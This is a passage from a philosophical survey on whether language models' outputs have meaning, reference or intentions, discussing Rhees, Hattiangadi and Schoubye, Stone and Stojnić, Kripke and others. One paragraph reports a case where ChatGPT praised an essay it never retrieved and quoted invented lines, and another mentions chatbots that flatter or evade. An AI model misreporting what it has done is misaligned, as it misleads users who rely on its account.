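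Rhees replied that such reactions don't determine how people go on from them. People, unlike cats, can discuss whether someone's fright was normal or a sign of illness. A child learns what "red" means by joining in the life of people who talk about colours. The 2006 article sides with Malcolm and argues that Rhees makes language the child's only link with the world. That seems unfair to Rhees, who granted that people couldn't talk to each other unless they agreed in their reactions, and denied only that the reactions were the foundation.

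The article's other charge is more serious. If sense comes entirely from our ways of talking, it argues, Rhees is close to Protagoras, the sophist who said that man is the measure of all things, and our words no longer answer to anything beyond us. The article's remedy is that God measures our thought, but one can take the charge seriously without accepting the remedy. An example of Cockburn's suggests a reply. If someone insists that bluebells are purple, you would try to persuade him that they are blue by talking about bluebells and how like other blue things they are, not by discussing his standards for using colour words. Our talk about bluebells can therefore be entirely a human practice and still answer to the flowers.

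Malcolm's defence of the builders does not extend to language models. On his account, the builders are speakers because of how they lived before they had words, and a model trained on text had no life before words. Someone who thinks Rhees was too strict about the builders may therefore apply a stricter standard than his to chatbots.

Another reply is that Rhees mistook a poor language for an impossible one. The tribe is imaginable, though unlikely. It would not use its words in cooking or weaving, and peoples with simple tools don't in fact have simple languages. Wittgenstein later gives the builders numerals and words like "there" and "this". If we add "cracked" and "yesterday", the assistant can complain about yesterday's slab. There is no obvious step at which the signals become speech. Rhees could accept that, since the lack of a sharp boundary doesn't make the two ends alike. But the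 four calls may then be a very small amount of speech, and not merely signals as he needs them to be.

Robert Brandom (2018), in *Inferentialism, Normative Pragmatism, and Metalinguistic Expressivism*, writes that the builders' game is "only a vocal, but not a truly verbal practice". He argues that a command has to say what to do. Nobody can give such a command with "Bring a slab" unless he can also say "This is a slab", just as "Shut the door" makes sense only among people who can say that the door is shut. Since the builders can't assert anything, they can't give orders either.

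Rhees and Brandom reach the same verdict for different reasons, as a small change to the example shows. Suppose the builders learn to say "This slab is cracked, so it won't bear the weight" and to challenge each other's reasons, but still speak only on the site. They now seem to meet Brandom's requirement. Rhees would still want to know what their talk had to do with the rest of their lives. He would also reject Brandom's order of explanation, if Hertzberg is right that for Rhees utterances can stand in deductive relations only because of their place in people's lives. A language model is much more like these builders than like the original pair.

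### Whether the life has to come first

Rhees wrote that we can't say people are able to converse *because* they have a common life. Cockburn takes the reason to be that their common life isn't separate from their conversations. Even their agreement in how they use the word "pain" consists partly in what they say to each other, for instance when one asks "Can we move him now?" and another answers that he is still in dreadful pain. So even if speaking requires a life, we can't first establish that a language model lacks one and then conclude that it can't speak. We have to look at the talk itself and at what becomes of it afterwards. Since some of what matters happens later, ten minutes of fluent exchange can't prove that there was a conversation either.

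In *Language and Conversation* (1990), Raimond Gaita also holds that language is essentially connected with the cultures and histories of peoples, and he complains that analytic philosophers think this matters only to literature. He quotes a 1946 remark by Wittgenstein about the disgust we feel when we utter an invented Esperanto word, which is cold and has no associations. Esperanto is an awkward example for this view, because some families have since brought up children in it, which shows that an invented vocabulary can acquire a history. Unlike newly invented words, a language model's words come from text full of the histories of peoples, but the model itself may have no place in those histories.

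The premise that remarks bear on one another also needs qualifying. Cora Diamond, another philosopher whom Rhees influenced, criticised people who treat language games as real compartments, so that what someone says in one activity could never matter to another. Hertzberg agrees, but adds that it is just as wrong to assume that all uses of an expression must be connected. A man's jokes about death need not bear on what he tells his doctor. Rhees's argument requires only some such connections in a speaker's life.

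Hertzberg raises a deeper doubt in both of his essays. Rhees describes how remarks hang together and how people come to express themselves, but he also asks us to keep our conversations genuine, and Hertzberg doesn't know how the descriptive strand connects to the ethical one. He illustrates this with Hemingway's story "Hills Like White Elephants", in which a man and a woman waiting for a train discuss whether she should have an abortion, without either using the word. He keeps telling her how simple the operation is, as though the procedure were all that worried her. In the end she says "please" seven times in a row and asks him to stop talking. Their conversation fails by Rhees's ethical standard, but they are plainly speaking, and each knows exactly what the other is trying to do. Genuineness therefore can't be a requirement for speech. A chatbot that flatters or evades may be a bad conversation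 partner, but that is no reason to deny that it says anything.

### Putting a model in the builders' place

Applied to a language model, the fifth premise is that the model has only a skill in producing and responding to words. Whether this is true depends on whether the model has each of the things that Rhees thought a skill could lack.

Rhees's child learns to tell you something and also tries to tell you. Whether a model tries to tell us anything depends on whether it has intentions. Its user may well feel she has been told when the last train leaves, but so did the passengers who heard the recorded announcement about the train to Leeds. Her feeling therefore doesn't show that the model was trying to tell her.

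Models do best at relating one remark to another, at least within a conversation. If a user mentions that her brother is a vegetarian and later asks for a dinner menu, a good chatbot leaves out meat. It is less clear whether a model's remarks have a bearing beyond the conversation. Two strangers on a train can have a real conversation even if they never meet again, because each has a life elsewhere in which it may make a difference. A chat often leaves no trace in the model, but a model that works for days as an agent can act for or against what it wrote on the first day. Experimenters can test whether models keep to what they said.

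It is harder to say whose remarks they are. The same weights may be used in thousands of conversations at once, and the output may blame John for what happened in one and excuse him in another. We would call a person who did this two-faced. But whether a model has contradicted itself depends on whether the speaker is the set of weights, the single conversation or the character that the developers gave it. Rhees doesn't settle this, because he assumes we know who the speaker is when he talks about a speaker's life.

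The difference between meaning something and pretending matters in the French lesson, which people can now have with a chatbot. Suppose a learner breaks off from the exercise and writes, in French, that her mother died this morning. A well-trained chatbot will drop the grammar and offer sympathy, as a teacher would. Some people will say that the sympathy is fake. Others will say that it can't be real or fake, any more than the condolences printed on a card in a shop can. Only the second criticism supports Rhees's conclusion, because accusing a chatbot of faking sympathy grants that it could have meant it. Experiments on lying and self-report may help to decide whether it is right to talk about a model as meaning or faking what it says.

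The suspicion remains that a chatbot is a sophist, since training on people's preferences is uncomfortably close to measuring speech by its effects. But inferring from this that a model has only a knack for winning approval would repeat the redescription fallacy. Besides, the sophists could speak, and Rhees thought they had a bad theory of what they were doing, not that they were only making noises.

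How coherent a model's outputs are, and whether it has anything more than a skill, depend on the model, so the answers could change with the next one. Telling and meaning also depend on how other people treat the speaker. For someone to tell you something, you usually have to take him as telling you, and the question of whether he means it arises only if somebody is inclined to ask. Wittgensteinians who write about chatbots have mostly been concerned with this role of other people.

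### Talking to ChatGPT about music

Beran (2026), in *Alone Together*, describes his attempts to get music tips from ChatGPT. He was looking for songs with a quality he calls "melancholic euphoria", and gave "Pack Yr Romantic Mind" by the band Stereolab as an example. ChatGPT told him that the song combined upbeat elements with haunting undertones. An early version recommended "Karma Police" by Radiohead and "Rebellion (Lies)" by Arcade Fire, which struck him as wide of the mark. A later version did better, and even named a few songs that were already on his playlist, but it never surprised him with something he loved. (He did make one happy discovery through ChatGPT, in a conversation about something else.)

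Beran compares his situation to that of a diarist in the *Investigations* who writes "S" whenever he has a certain sensation. The diarist can't define "S", and nobody else can check his entries. Whatever seems right to him is right, and Wittgenstein concludes that there is no such thing as being right here. Beran began to suspect that "melancholic euphoria" was a term like "S". He could tell ChatGPT to ask him to be clearer, but he thought this was no better than checking a newspaper report by buying more copies of the same paper, another of Wittgenstein's examples.

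Beran's friends can't define melancholic euphoria either, and their tips may be no better than ChatGPT's. If one of them put on "Rebellion (Lies)", he would laugh at them and the evening would go on. When ChatGPT suggests the same song, he dismisses it, and after a while he stops trying. He attributes the difference to trust. He uses the word for the way people take it for granted that they are trying to make sense to each other, even when they momentarily fail, rather than for a feeling.

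Beran says he is making no claim about the abilities or minds of chatbots. The episode would be weak evidence for such a claim anyway, since it is one man's experience, partly with old systems, and he admits that his request was somewhat unfair. A better tip from a chatbot wouldn't answer his main point, because his friends' tips needn't be good. A better objection is that people can talk without much trust. A man may listen to the musical opinions of a colleague he can't stand, and both of them are still speaking. Beran has described something missing from many exchanges with chatbots, but its absence doesn't turn an exchange into signalling.

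He also reports a suggestion by Pelland and colleagues that without shared human ground we can't interpret a model's mistakes as systematic, and that the mistakes follow no rule. One of his own footnotes seems to count against this. He wrote to his chatbots in English about Stereolab, a band with partly French roots, and they recommended only British, American and Nordic artists. This mistake has a pattern, and a friend who knew only English-language pop might make it too.

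Beran concludes that we don't yet have the concepts or the imagination to take an "attitude towards a soul" towards a chatbot. The phrase comes from Wittgenstein, who said that his attitude towards another man was an attitude towards a soul, not an *opinion* that the man had one. When a friend cries out, we treat him as someone from the start, rather than working out from the evidence that he has a mind and then deciding to help him.

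Some people already seem to treat chatbots in this way. Williams (2025) writes about people who grieve for them. According to Beran, Williams argues that relating to a chatbot as a person is only a derivative or "parasitic" case of the attitude. One reading is that the mourner's responses belong primarily to relationships between human beings, and she extends them to the chatbot as a child extends them to a doll. But an attitude that starts as derivative can later become independent, and Beran leaves room for this when he says that trust between people and chatbots might still be built.

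Our attitude toward a speaker can't alone settle whether it has said something. Suppose Cockburn's tramp says that he is in pain, and a passer-by hears only noise. The tramp has still told him something, and the fault lies with the passer-by. If people can be wrong to withhold the attitude, they can presumably also be wrong to extend it, and then something about the speaker must make the difference. So we still have to ask what the model can do.

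Gubelmann (2023) approaches this question through Wittgenstein's idea that mastering a language means being able to use it. In Beran's summary, he holds that language models still fall short of linguistic understanding, but that nothing in principle prevents them from reaching it. He was writing about systems such as GPT-3 and the first ChatGPT, so his claim that models fall short may be more dated than his claim that they could succeed. On Wittgenstein's view of mastery, a model that came to use words as we do would need nothing further to count as having mastered the language.

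Much then depends on what "use" includes. Beran mentions Ian Ground's caution that we may need to distinguish use from usage. The word "sorry" shows how the two could differ. Its usage is the pattern in which it appears, such as its tendency to follow complaints and often come before "for the delay". A model can reproduce this pattern as well as any of us. The word's use includes apologising, and someone who sincerely apologises for being late will generally try to be on time the next day.

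## Whether words need a speaker's intentions to mean or refer

When a chatbot writes "Sorry for the delay", perhaps nobody has apologised. It is a further question whether the word "sorry" on the screen means what it usually means in English. Most people would say that of course it does. Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, argue that it means nothing:

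1. An output has a literal meaning only if whatever produced it had certain intentions.
2. Language models don't have intentions of that kind.
3. So their outputs have no literal meaning.

This conclusion applies to sentence meaning as well as speaker meaning. If it is right, "Madrid is the capital of Spain" is neither true nor false when Claude produces it, and people can assess it against the facts only by pretending that somebody said it.

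### Bats, glasses and boots

The case for the first premise begins with ambiguity. English has two words spelled "bat", one for a flying mammal and one for a piece of sports equipment. Suppose Sita says, "A bat is stuck in the window." She thinks she sees the animal, but everyone else can see that it is a cricket bat. Her listeners will take her to be talking about the cricket bat. Hattiangadi and Schoubye think most people would still judge that she said something false. If so, her intention settles which word she used, even when her listeners' best interpretation is different.

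Pronouns raise the same problem. In "Sita saw Maya from a distance. She was wearing her red glasses", "she" and "her" could each refer to either woman, which makes four readings. Most readers first suppose that Maya is wearing her own glasses, but if they already know that Sita can't see far without hers, they may decide that Sita is wearing them. Adjectives like "tall" raise the problem too. If Malik is five and measures 130 centimetres, "Malik is quite tall" is true compared with other boys his age and false compared with people in general. Hattiangadi and Schoubye argue that in each case only the speaker's intention can pick out one reading, so a model without intentions hasn't said any particular thing.

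That still leaves sentences that aren't ambiguous. To cover them, the argument has to become more general:

1. Marks and sounds have no meaning in themselves, and infinitely many possible languages could give them different meanings.
2. A community's conventions give them the meanings they have, and those conventions could have been different.
3. So something has to settle which conventions govern a particular use.
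4. Only the speaker's intentions and related attitudes can settle this.
5. So without them, no use of any expression has a meaning.

Sita's next sentence is "There is something in the boot." In Canada a boot is footwear, while in Britain it can also be the luggage space of a car, and her intention determines which English she is speaking. But she isn't free to mean whatever she likes. Among Canadians in Toronto, she has no reason to expect anyone to think of a car, so she can't properly use the sentence to talk about one.

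The fourth step is the doubtful one. Someone who knows both varieties of English may well choose between them, but a woman in Leeds who has never heard of the Canadian usage speaks British English because of where she learned it, and it is hard to identify any choice she made. Hattiangadi and Schoubye reply that the attitudes they require are implicit. Sita has two concepts, one for each kind of bat. Her belief about what "bat" means consists in how her concepts match the words she knows. Her intention consists in her speaking because of a thought that contains the animal concept. This reply makes the requirement much easier for ordinary speakers to meet, and also easier for a machine.

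### Whether a model could have such intentions

Hattiangadi and Schoubye give several reasons to think that models don't meet even this requirement. The software cuts text into tokens for efficiency, without regard to meaning, and "bat" gets the same number whether the text is about the animal or the sports equipment. The same kind of network can process images or proteins, and nothing in the numbers marks them as words. Training only rewards predicting tokens, so if a model had implicit beliefs, they would be beliefs about which tokens go together.

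They also compare how people and models answer a question. Someone asks Sita how to get from Jackson Heights to New York University. She remembers that the F train goes from Roosevelt Avenue to West 4th Street and says so. She could have worded it differently, but each version would have given the same directions. A model picks its tokens partly at random, and may give incompatible directions if asked twice.

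The point about tokens holds only for the first step of the computation. Goldstein and Levinstein explain in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* that a model starts with a fixed vector (a long list of numbers) for each token, and its layers then update that vector using the tokens before it. "Bat" therefore ends up with different vectors in "Out of the cave flew a bat" and "The cricketer picked up his bat". Stone and Stojnić cite studies which found that models encode fine-grained senses of words. If an implicit intention is a connection from an internal representation to behaviour, then a state that distinguishes the two bats and affects what the model outputs next is at least a candidate for one. A sceptic can reply that the state distinguishes two patterns of usage rather than two kinds of thing, which may be right, but the point about tokens doesn't establish it.

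The point about training is close to the redescription fallacy, since it moves from what developers rewarded to a conclusion about everything a model could have beliefs about. The comparison with Sita is more troubling, because if she sent one traveller to the F train and the next, who was going to the same place, to a train that doesn't go there, we would start to wonder what she believed.

### Useful pretence

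Anyone who holds that chatbots' outputs are meaningless must explain why people learn so much from them. Hattiangadi and Schoubye borrow an example from the philosopher Hilary Putnam, in which an ant's trail in the sand happens to look like a sentence, here one about a bat. An observer, Sita, knows an ant made the trail but can't help reading it, in effect pretending that a competent speaker of English wrote it. They call the result *ersatz meaning* and think that chatbots' outputs have only this. If a user asks a chatbot whether any mammals can fly and it replies that a bat can, she takes "bat" to mean the animal, because only that reading answers her question and is likely to teach her something.

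For example, their own paper cites ChatGPT for the average height of five-year-old boys (102 to 109 centimetres). On their view, the figures were not about boys, but it was still useful to treat them as an answer.

This explains why outputs seem meaningful better than it explains why the pretence is useful. Stone and Stojnić quote the columnist Ezra Klein, who needed a camp for his children on two awkward dates. GPT-5 gave him almost a dozen options, all real, and he enrolled the children in one. Pretending that the list meant something couldn't have made it accurate. It was presumably accurate because it carried information from texts that people had written about those camps. Hattiangadi and Schoubye could accept this, since smoke carries information about fire without meaning anything in a language. But then the output carries information about what it seems to describe, which the ant's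 trail does not, and Klein needed that information.

### A lower bar

Stone and Stojnić present the dispute as three claims that can't all be true: (1) chatbots' sentences are meaningful, (2) sentences are meaningful only if their producer has intentions to communicate, and (3) chatbots have no such intentions. Hattiangadi and Schoubye, like other sceptics such as Ostertag, reject the first. Cappelen and Dever reject the third. Stone and Stojnić reject the second, which they think is false of people's sentences too.

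Their evidence comes from slips of the tongue. A quiz contestant wants to say that cats belong to the family Felidae, but she says "Rats belong to the family Felidae." She loses the point because her sentence is false. She used the word "rats" without intending to, and it still had its ordinary meaning.

On their account, a word gets into a sentence as follows:

1. A speaker's mind stores words in a network. The concept she wants to express activates several connected words, and the most active one wins, whether or not it is the one she intended.
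2. Each stored word has a history that runs back, through the people she learned it from, to whoever coined it. "Racket" in tennis goes back through French and Latin to an Arabic word for the palm of the hand, while "racket" meaning noise began in Middle English as an imitation of the sound.
3. The winning word brings its conventional meaning with it, and no further intention is needed.

They argue that a trained model does something similar enough. During training, the loss pushes the vectors for "racket" one way when words like "tennis" and "serve" are nearby, and another way when the nearby words are like "din" and "banging". When the model writes "racket", one of these patterns, learned from people's uses of the word, helps to produce it, whereas no such selection occurs when wind happens to trace "racket" in the sand.

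This account gives the same verdict as Hattiangadi and Schoubye's on Sita's mistake about the bat. Her concept of the animal activated the word for the animal, so she said something false. The selected word was also the one she intended, so her case can't decide between intention and selection. Suppose instead that Sita sees a tennis racket in the window and tries to say so, but "bat" comes out. She intended neither of the two words "bat". Stone and Stojnić can say that she used the sporting one and said something false. Hattiangadi and Schoubye must either find an implicit intention behind the slip or hold that she said nothing. If they count the selected word as implicitly intended, the two sides have little left to disagree about except what goes on inside a model.

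When the chatbot wrote about flying mammals, the question would have activated the pattern for the animal, so on the low-bar view "bat" meant the animal. If a user asks for any English sentence and gets "A bat is stuck in the window", perhaps neither pattern was active enough to settle what "bat" meant. Green, in *Large Language Models and the Varieties of Meaning*, accepts this kind of result for "Aristotle", which can name the philosopher or the shipping magnate Onassis. Context usually settles the meaning. When nothing does, the sentence is ambiguous, as people's sentences sometimes are without their noticing, but that doesn't make all the other sentences meaningless.

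Pronouns are harder for the low-bar view. Stone and Stojnić argue that rules of language, not intentions, determine what a pronoun refers to. Their best example is "Margaret Thatcher admires Ronald Reagan, and George W. Bush absolutely worships her." Hearers judge that the speaker has used the wrong pronoun for Reagan, even if the speaker explains at once that she meant Thatcher. When two clauses are parallel, a pronoun in object position seems to refer to the object of the first clause, even if the result is silly.

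But in "Phil tickled Stanley, and Liz poked him", "him" refers to Stanley if the clauses are being compared and to Phil if Liz was reacting to what he did. The rule can't determine the referent until the connection between the clauses is fixed, and for a human speaker the obvious candidate for fixing it is what she wanted to convey. Stone and Stojnić treat the two readings as different structures that sound alike. Their account then requires the process that produces the sentence to select a structure, as it selects a word. Models may select structures this way, but studies of word senses don't show that they do.

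In another of their cases, a doctor points at Room 9 and says that "she" should have her medication. He means Mary, but Mary has swapped rooms with Jane. A nurse who gives Jane the medication can fairly say that she followed the instruction. Here the public evidence determines who "she" refers to, whereas the speaker's intention determined the reference in the story of Sita and the cricket bat. Perhaps the doctor intended to refer both to Mary and to the patient in Room 9, and only the second intention fixed the reference. In any case, an intention to refer to someone isn't enough to make a word refer to her.

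Green reaches a similar conclusion with a shorter argument. The philosopher J. L. Austin said that someone performs a *phatic act* when she utters words as belonging to a certain vocabulary and grammar. Green could utter the Swahili sentence "Mbwa anabweka" with a feel for which word is the noun and which is the verb, but without knowing that it means "the dog barks". His words would still have that meaning, and they could be true. Since models are sensitive to grammar, he argues, they perform phatic acts too, and their words keep their usual meaning.

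Koch, in *What does it take to establish reference in LLMs?*, replies that phatic acts also need intentions, because someone whose cough sounds like "go" hasn't said "go". This example isn't decisive, since a cough also lacks sensitivity to grammar. His other example is stronger. If he makes up the name "Buguhajorishka" and someone happens to be called that, he hasn't referred to that person, however good his grammar is. Something more specific has to connect a name with its bearer.

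### The octopus and the coconut

This demand for a connection with the world was already at the centre of an earlier stage of the dispute. In 2020 the linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller imagined a superintelligent octopus that eavesdrops on people on land until it can imitate their use of "coconut" perfectly. Koch, in *Babbling Stochastic Parrots?*, summarises their argument, which runs roughly as follows:

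1. To know what a word means, you have to be able to connect what people say with it to the world.
2. The octopus has only ever had access to the form of the words.
3. Form alone doesn't supply the connection.
4. So the octopus doesn't know what "coconut" means, and neither does a model trained only on text.

The conclusion is about what the octopus *knows*. It could still send the sentence "The coconuts are ripe" to someone on land, and the sentence could be true, just as Green's Swahili could be. Green complains that sceptics often conclude that a machine's words lack meaning because the machine lacks understanding or intention. The octopus argument also applies less clearly to models that take in pictures of coconuts along with the word.

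Steven Piantadosi and Felix Hill replied in 2022 by rejecting the first premise. They hold that a concept's meaning consists in its relations to other concepts, a view called conceptual role semantics, and that a model can learn many of those relations from text. The clearest case is "and". From "It is raining" and "It is cold" you may infer "It is raining and it is cold", and from that you may infer either part. On this argument, a model that follows these rules means *and* by "and".

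Hattiangadi and Schoubye object that an electronic circuit can follow the same pattern. An AND-gate gives a high voltage only when both of its inputs are high, but its output doesn't mean that two things are true. They conclude that "and" expresses conjunction only if the sentences it joins already mean something, which they deny of the sentences in a model's output. This objection relies on their earlier argument and adds little to it. Piantadosi and Hill also don't need to rely on a single word. A circuit can share the role of "and" but not also the roles of "because", "coconut" and "Tuesday", and a whole network of roles is much harder to match by accident.

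Conceptual roles help least with proper names, because people can use a name perfectly well when they know almost nothing about its bearer or have only false beliefs about it.

### How a name is handed on

Reference is the relation between a word and the thing it is about. In *Naming and Necessity* (1980), Saul Kripke describes how a name might get its reference. Parents name their baby, they talk about him to friends, and the name passes from person to person. Someone at the far end of such a chain can refer to Richard Feynman, even if she couldn't tell him from the physicist Murray Gell-Mann. Kripke adds that when she learns the name, she must intend to use it with the same reference as the person she got it from. If she hears "Napoleon" and gives the name to her pet aardvark, she isn't referring to the emperor.

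Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen (2024) apply this picture to language models. In an example of theirs, as adapted by Hattiangadi and Schoubye, Lucy has never heard of Peano until she reads on an unreliable web page that he proved the incompleteness of arithmetic. Gödel actually proved it. When Lucy repeats the claim to her teacher, she still says something false about Peano, because the web page connects her to him through the community that uses his name, even though nothing she knows does. Mandelkern and Linzen argue that a model's training text connects it to Peano in the same way, because its inputs are "not just forms, but forms with particular histories of meaningful use". They think reference requires at most a slight intention, something like a general intention to belong to a linguistic community, and they see no clear argument that models can't have it. Hattiangadi and Schoubye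 answer that resolving ambiguities takes more specific intentions.

Koch tries to do without the intention altogether:

1. When someone learns a name, something has to ensure that her later uses continue the earlier ones.
2. In people, an intention does this. Afterwards the name keeps its reference unless they decide to change it.
3. In a language model, the design does this, because developers build models to use words as the training texts use them.
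4. So names in a model's output refer to whatever they refer to in the training texts.

Green's objection is that models and people use words very differently. Koch replies, reasonably, that he is talking about what developers built models to do, not how they do it. His claim that a model can't depart from the established use of a name, because it has no intentions, is harder to defend. If a user asks for a good name for an aardvark, a chatbot may well suggest "Napoleon" and then write that Napoleon needs a bath. People often reuse names, and a system built to write as they do will reuse them too. So the design can preserve reference in the usual cases, but it doesn't determine which cases are usual.

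The essay *Does ChatGPT refer with Names?* denies that the chain exists. It argues that training uses people's posts only as data about which words follow which. It compares this to counting the "ands" in Kant and A. J. Ayer to find the average for a philosophy book, where what Kant meant makes no difference to the count. The comparison is a little unfair, because counting "ands" discards everything Kant wrote about, whereas a model retains enough information to distinguish Tom Jones the singer from the novel of that name. The essay itself grants that a trained model has "implicitly internalized a semantics". It also relies on ChatGPT's own description of how it works, which is weak support, because ChatGPT's output in the same exchange included a statement that it was reproducing published accounts.

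The essay proposes instead that reference comes from the people who designed the system. A father and son, both called Samuel, share an e-mail account, and their bank's computer sends a message to "SAMUEL". The message is for one of them because of the bank's general arrangements with its customers, even though no employee had either man in mind. Similarly, a thermostat can display a true temperature because its designers meant it to.

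The shared e-mail account also helps answer one of Hattiangadi and Schoubye's objections. In 2021 Cappelen and Dever proposed that a name in an AI system denotes the main causal source of the information the system took in under that name. Hattiangadi and Schoubye reply that a chatbot telling a customer called Muhammad his credit score might then be referring to Muhammad Ali. The bank's e-mail avoids that problem because of the account it came from, and a chatbot connected to the customer's records could avoid it too.

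Lucy's mistake raises a problem for the essay, which suggests that a model treats names more or less as descriptions. Suppose a model's training text contained nothing about Peano except the claim that he proved the incompleteness of arithmetic. If "Peano" in the model's output stood for whoever fits that description, it would refer to Gödel, and "Peano proved the incompleteness of arithmetic" would be true. The chain gives a better answer here, because anyone who knew the history would correct the output by saying "No, that was Gödel", which assumes that the output was about Peano.

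Stone and Stojnić doubt that designers' intentions can determine what a chatbot's words refer to. The engineers of an automatic weather report can set a rule in advance for turning each measurement into words, but a chatbot's designers have no such rule to set. Nobody at OpenAI decided that when ChatGPT wrote "those pieces" to a particular user, the phrase should refer to her essays. Some philosophers appeal instead to what training selected a model's states to do, which doesn't depend on anyone's intentions.

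### A name for something new

In *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, Lederman and Mahowald (2024) develop the idea of inherited meaning and look for cases where it fails. They use *bibliotechnism* for the view that models pass on what people have said and have no beliefs, desires or intentions of their own. If a page about Shakespeare blows into a faulty photocopier, the copy still refers to Shakespeare. A program that swaps names could turn "Shakespeare was born in 1564" into "Plato was born in 1564". Perhaps nobody had written that sentence before, but it is meaningful and false. By contrast, if a program that draws single words at random produced the Shakespeare sentence, each word might keep its meaning, but the sentence as a whole would be an accident.

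They suggest that a model's new sentences are coherent because the model responds to whether its training text is intelligible, meaning that someone could understand it using the conventions of the language. Models trained on English mostly produce intelligible English, but they would produce gibberish if they were trained on it.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye agree that photocopies are meaningful but deny that language models preserve meaning as copiers do. They imagine a language, English\*, with the grammar of English but wildly different meanings. If the statistics of the training text stayed the same, the model would learn the same weights, so they conclude that it can't have been responding to meaning. But this test holds the statistics fixed, and meaning would affect the model through them, because what people write depends on what their words mean. By the same test, a mercury thermometer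 doesn't respond to temperature, since its reading wouldn't change if the room got hotter and the mercury somehow didn't expand.

Lederman and Mahowald think new names are the real difficulty for bibliotechnism. They asked GPT-4 to choose a historical figure, invent a new name for that person and give some facts. It wrote about "Marion Starlight", who was born in the 18th century, was involved in the Committee of Public Safety during the French Revolution, and was executed in the Thermidorian Reaction. The name seems to refer to Robespierre, but no training text had used it for him. In a clearer case, a model draws a new picture out of typed characters, names the parts and describes them. These names can't have been inherited, because the parts didn't exist until the model drew them.

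If the model has no intentions, someone else's must attach the new name to its bearer. The people who rated responses in post-training seem unnecessary, since models without that training could probably do the task too. The developers could have built the same model just to measure how probable sentences are, and it would be odd if that changed what "Marion Starlight" referred to. The user could be a program that generates prompts at random and happens to produce this one. That leaves the readers, whom Lederman and Mahowald consider the most promising option for bibliotechnists. But if readers' interpretations are enough, then a frog that had evolved to croak something like "rain" only on nights before rainy days would be speaking English, because listeners could learn the next day's weather from it. These judgments about strange cases can be disputed, but together they make it hard to find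 a human whose intentions attached the name.

Stone and Stojnić answer that nobody's intentions are needed to fix what words refer to. Suppose a friend plays the same game and has the revolutionary politician Paul Barras in mind, but muddles the history and gives Robespierre's life. They think the text is still about Robespierre. One could just as well say that the friend has told you falsehoods about Barras, as Lucy told her teacher a falsehood about Peano. In their second, more convincing example, the friend draws a rooster and a frog and writes "Ted is the rooster and Fred is the croaker", but meant to name them the other way round. Ted is still the rooster, because the sentence assigns the names. Kripke allowed that a description can fix the reference of a new name, and Koch thinks a model could in principle introduce names in this way. If so, a new name may need only a naming sentence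 that is already meaningful in order to refer.

Lederman and Mahowald explore the solution that the model itself intends to name something. This is easier to accept on *interpretationism*, a theory of mind associated with Donald Davidson and Daniel Dennett. It holds that a system has beliefs, desires and intentions if and only if supposing that it has them explains its behaviour well. A good explanation, as they spell it out, makes accurate predictions, makes them in many different circumstances and is easy to use. Gravity predicts an apple's fall better than a "desire" to reach the ground would, but a friend's desires are a far better guide to whether she will buy a coffee than the physics of her atoms.

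Someone who talked to ELIZA, a chatbot of the 1960s, might have credited it with a mind. An interpretationist would call that a mistake, because ELIZA's simple rules explain its behaviour better, including its failures. A large model has no such simple explanation, and a full one would involve more arithmetic than anyone could follow. Suppose a model has labelled the cockerel in its drawing "Ted". If the hypothesis that it means the cockerel by "Ted" predicts how it will use the name in its next ten answers, and similar hypotheses work well elsewhere, an interpretationist will say that the model intends to refer to the cockerel. "Ted" then gets its reference much as a baby's name does. The model doesn't have to be conscious or especially intelligent for this.

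This argument depends on interpretationism, which many philosophers don't accept. The theory is also vague about how much a system can fail and still count as having beliefs. Models contradict themselves and sometimes get the right answer for the wrong reasons. Lederman and Mahowald compare these failures to people's slips of the tongue and false memories, which nobody takes as evidence that people have no beliefs. But the comparison works only if the failures are exceptions, and how often they occur varies between models.

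### Going the whole hog

Cappelen and Dever (2025) defend a much stronger claim, that ChatGPT is "a full-blown linguistic and cognitive agent", on a par with human beings. As Stone and Stojnić and Goldstein and Levinstein describe it, their case starts from what users observe:

1. ChatGPT answers questions, makes suggestions and follows instructions.
2. Whatever does these things understands, believes and wants something.
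3. So ChatGPT understands, believes and wants things.

If an established theory of communication implies otherwise, they think the theory is probably modelled too closely on human beings. They also think users' descriptions of what chatbots do are reliable enough that philosophers should be slow to overrule them.

Stone and Stojnić object that this doesn't tell us what ChatGPT's intentions would consist in. On many accounts, someone who forms an intention commits herself to something and stops considering options that conflict with it. A system trained to produce high-scoring replies need not be committed to anything in that way. Stone and Stojnić also describe a conversation that casts doubt on users' descriptions of ChatGPT. In 2025 the writer Amanda Guinzburg asked ChatGPT to help her choose essays to send to a literary agent. It called one "stunning" without having retrieved it, and later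 quoted lines she had never written. Anyone who saw only the start of the exchange would have said that ChatGPT had read the essay.

Cappelen and Dever could reply that people bluff too, and that bluffing takes a mind. That is a fair answer to someone who thinks the episode proves ChatGPT mindless, but the description "it has read my essay" was still false, however natural it was. The first premise has a similar weakness. People also say that a medical test "found" something, without meaning that the test searched for it. "It answered my question" might be literally true, or it might be loose talk of the same kind, so the argument needs independent evidence that ChatGPT answers questions in the sense that requires a mind.

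Goldstein and Levinstein look for such evidence by checking whether models meet the conditions set by existing theories of mind. They find a strong case that models represent the world internally. They are less sure that models have beliefs and desires, which would require outputs stable enough that the best explanation is that the model is pursuing goals. Models' behaviour in games suggests this but doesn't settle it.

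The low-bar view doesn't depend on whether models have intentions. Even if Cappelen and Dever are wrong and no model has ever intended anything, "Madrid is the capital of Spain" could still be a true English sentence when Claude produces it, and readers could still assess its sense and check it against the facts. It wouldn't follow that the facts guided the output, or that anyone was accountable for it.

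Stone and Stojnić illustrate this by imagining the same chat produced in different ways. In one version, hidden human workers type the replies. In another, a simple program stitches together passages from old documents. The sentences mean the same in both, and if one of them gives the wrong time for the last train, it is false in both. But a passenger who misses the train because of a worker's reply can ask him why he told her that, whereas if the program produced the reply, there may be nobody who said it.

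## Training function and the standard of truth

If a chatbot gives the wrong time for the last train, its reply is false because of what the English words mean, and people gave the words that meaning. Some philosophers think training can supply its own standard. On their view, states inside a model can be right or wrong about trains even if nobody reads the output, because training selected those states for carrying information about trains. The training function would then be one source of answerability to the facts, not only a rival to it.

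### The frog and the fly

When a small dark object crosses a frog's view, a pattern of activity in its brain makes the frog strike with its tongue. Both flies and bees cause this pattern. Millière and Buckner explain that if the pattern were about whatever causes it, it would mean "fly or bee", and the frog could never be wrong. Philosophers call this the disjunction problem.

Teleosemantics, the theory that a state's content depends on what selection kept it for, tries to solve the problem in four steps:

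1. A state's function is whatever earlier states of its kind did that explains why such states still exist.
2. The frog's state still exists because it carried information about flies and so helped frogs to catch them.
3. So its function is to carry information about flies.
4. A state with that function represents flies, and it misrepresents when something else sets it off.

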